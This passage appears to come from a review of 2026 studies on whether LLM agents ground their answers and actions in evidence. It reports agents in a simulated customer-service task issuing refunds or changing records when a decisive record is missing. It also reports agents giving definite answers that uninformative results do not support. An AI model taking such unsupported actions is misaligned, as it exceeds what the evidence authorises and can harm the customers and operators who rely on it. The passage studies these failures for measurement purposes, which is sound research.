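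The researchers combine the conditions into a score called evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts if the agent answers correctly with the original data, follows the flip, and either changes its answer or reports insufficient support after the withdrawal. The Claude models scored 41%. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, scored highest, at 56%, partly because it sometimes switched to another answer after a withdrawal without reporting a problem. Requiring agents to report insufficient support explicitly lowers every agent's score to between 17% and 28%.

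Ordinary scoring rewards the wrong behaviour on flipped data because it still uses the original answer key. A model acting as judge did no better when given that key. When it compared a run that followed the flipped data with one that did not, it ranked the run that followed the data higher only about 12% of the time. Telling the judge to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis did not support raised this to 82%.

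The opposite error occurred on four problems in which the agents had to estimate quantities from artificial genetic data. In one, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87, and −1.87 after the researchers swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so both answers failed, even though the estimate changed sign as it should have. Scoring the change in an estimate separately from its accuracy would detect such cases.

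### Taking an action without the evidence for it

An agent that lacks evidence can mislead a user with its answer, and it can also wrongly issue a refund or change a record. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before taking such actions. In a simulated customer-service task, for example, an agent must check that a charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund before refunding it. An agent that reads the right amount from a different charge has not met this requirement.

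One test used 43 tasks in which the evidence supported one action, then made a decisive record unavailable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still submitted an action in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. These rates were 37 to 45 percentage points lower than with the record available, so the agents did respond to its absence. In 65 of the 66 cases where they still acted, they had queried the tool that should have returned the record. It is therefore unlikely that they had simply failed to look for it, but it is unclear from the logs whether they noticed it was missing before they acted.

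Lin and colleagues then changed how the agents encountered the missing evidence.

| Condition, with the record unavailable | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Relevant tool results handed to the agent | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Requester says the record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |

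For all three agents, the requester's reassurance reduced actions more than receiving the relevant tool results did. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to absent evidence alone. The claim may also have drawn attention to the specific missing record, while the warning was general. A version in which the requester mentions the record without vouching for it would help separate these explanations.

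The warning made no clear difference for any of the three agents. With 43 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the warning did not solve the problem. A fall in actions also does not prove that the agents refused for the right reason, because responses in an invalid format counted as taking no action.

The same work shows why testing a model's judgement on prepared evidence is not enough. On 100 tasks, DeepSeek and GLM recognised a valid action 95% to 99% of the time when they were given the action and all its supporting evidence. When they had to gather the evidence and construct the action themselves, they succeeded on only 28% to 52% of the same tasks. However, every proposed action in the first condition was valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. A balanced test included valid, invalid and undecidable actions, and gave the agent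 the proposed action in both conditions. There the gap was usually much smaller, and for one version of GLM it reversed.

Another 175 tasks required the agent to investigate and then take no action. Across ten combinations of models and the software that ran them, the agents stopped before finishing the necessary investigation in 22% to 63% of cases. All of these cases would have passed if the score had counted only whether the agent refrained from acting.

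### Results that do not distinguish two causes

An agent sometimes obtains a relevant result that doesn't settle the question. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) examined this using simulated organisms whose 20 genes had invented names. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent ran experiments on the organism, named the fault and then tried to restore it to health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored only 55% for diagnosis. An agent can restore an organism without identifying its fault, because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another.

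To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues tested seven models in stages. The first probe gave the model two possible faults, the measurement each predicted and the measurement observed. The model could choose either fault or "undetermined". On 69 decisive results, accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00. On 43 results where the two predictions were almost the same, so the correct answer was always "undetermined", accuracy fell to between 0.30 and 0.53. Choosing at random among the three replies would give 0.33.

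Suppose fault A predicts 0.60, fault B predicts 0.62 and the experiment gives 0.63. The prompt included a warning that errors of up to about 0.05 were common, so either fault could easily have produced the result. The models usually chose the fault with the closer prediction.

This is a failure of abstention because the model gives a definite answer that its evidence does not support. The model has a relevant measurement and both predictions, but the measurement cannot show which fault is present if it would look much the same under either. Likewise, a document that dates the opening of the Orsley footbridge to the mid-1960s would not show whether it opened in 1964 or 1965.

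One could object that the closer prediction is slightly more likely to be correct. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, a result of 0.63 is about 1.6 times as probable under B as under A. Starting from even odds, a model should then give B a probability of about 61%. That might justify a weak preference, but the model was asked for a verdict and could answer "undetermined". The prompt gave no threshold for how strong the evidence had to be, so adding one would make the test fairer.

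In the second probe, the models also received a current hypothesis and had to choose whether to keep it, revise it or call the result uninformative. The models revised it in 5 to 13 of the 43 uninformative cases. An agent that does this during a long investigation could abandon a correct explanation because of noise. Small differences between the models mean little, since repeating the test changed some scores on uninformative results by up to 0.14.

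### Evidence that was missing and evidence that went unused

An agent can answer wrongly because it never obtained the necessary evidence, or because it obtained the evidence and did not use it. The agent's log gives a first indication of which happened. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, used 830 questions for which people had marked documents sufficient to derive the answer. For five of six open models, the search had returned none of these documents in 52% to 64% of the failures. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48%, or 24% excluding runs that ended without an answer.

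A log can mislead, however, because the searches returned only a snippet of each document. The answer might have been in a part that the agent never opened. Replaying a fixed record gives a more direct test:

1. Save everything the agent received, and cut the record just before its answer.
2. Check that the record contains enough evidence to settle the question.
3. Give the record to the model with its tools turned off, and ask the question again. If it still fails, it had the evidence and did not use it correctly.
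4. Give the same record to other models. If a model succeeds with this record but failed in its own investigation, it probably failed to gather the right evidence.

Gogleva and colleagues did this with records from 43 investigations, 42 of them by Opus 4.6. They first supplied two possible faults and the results to expect from every experiment under each fault. They then removed the expected results, and finally the faults too. The last column shows how often each model found the fault when it investigated the same organisms itself.

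| Model | Faults and predictions given | Faults given | Neither given | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

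When given the predictions, the models could find the decisive result among a median of 22 experiments. Without them, accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, compared with about 0.50 for guessing between the two faults. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to work out what each fault would cause. This is a failure to use the evidence, because the record was the same with and without the predictions.

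GPT-4o found the fault in 9% of its own investigations and 37% of the fixed records, so it seems to have both gathered poor evidence and used evidence badly. Opus 4.6 scored 58% on both, which is unsurprising because nearly all the fixed records were its own. The results do not all fit a simple sequence of increasing difficulty, since Qwen 3.5 did much better at naming the fault unaided than at choosing between two.

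When the evidence comes from a program that always gives the same output, experimenters can test more steps of the process separately. Zhang and colleagues reran the agents' 11,007 simulations to check whether each agent had calculated the correct value, seen it and answered with it. They also stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued each run in two ways. The model was 71.2% accurate with the report in its input and 61.8% accurate with only the table of contents. Both continuations used the same simulation, so the difference in accuracy came from how the model received the result.

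Replaying a written record requires only the same text, but continuing an agent's run also requires restoring the files, tools and random settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that this restoration can fail. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

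The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final scores had been the same throughout, so comparing only those would have missed the problem. Before editing anything, an experimenter should therefore continue from the saved state without changes and compare each step with the original run. If the model's behaviour varies between runs, the experimenter has to compare rates over repeated continuations.
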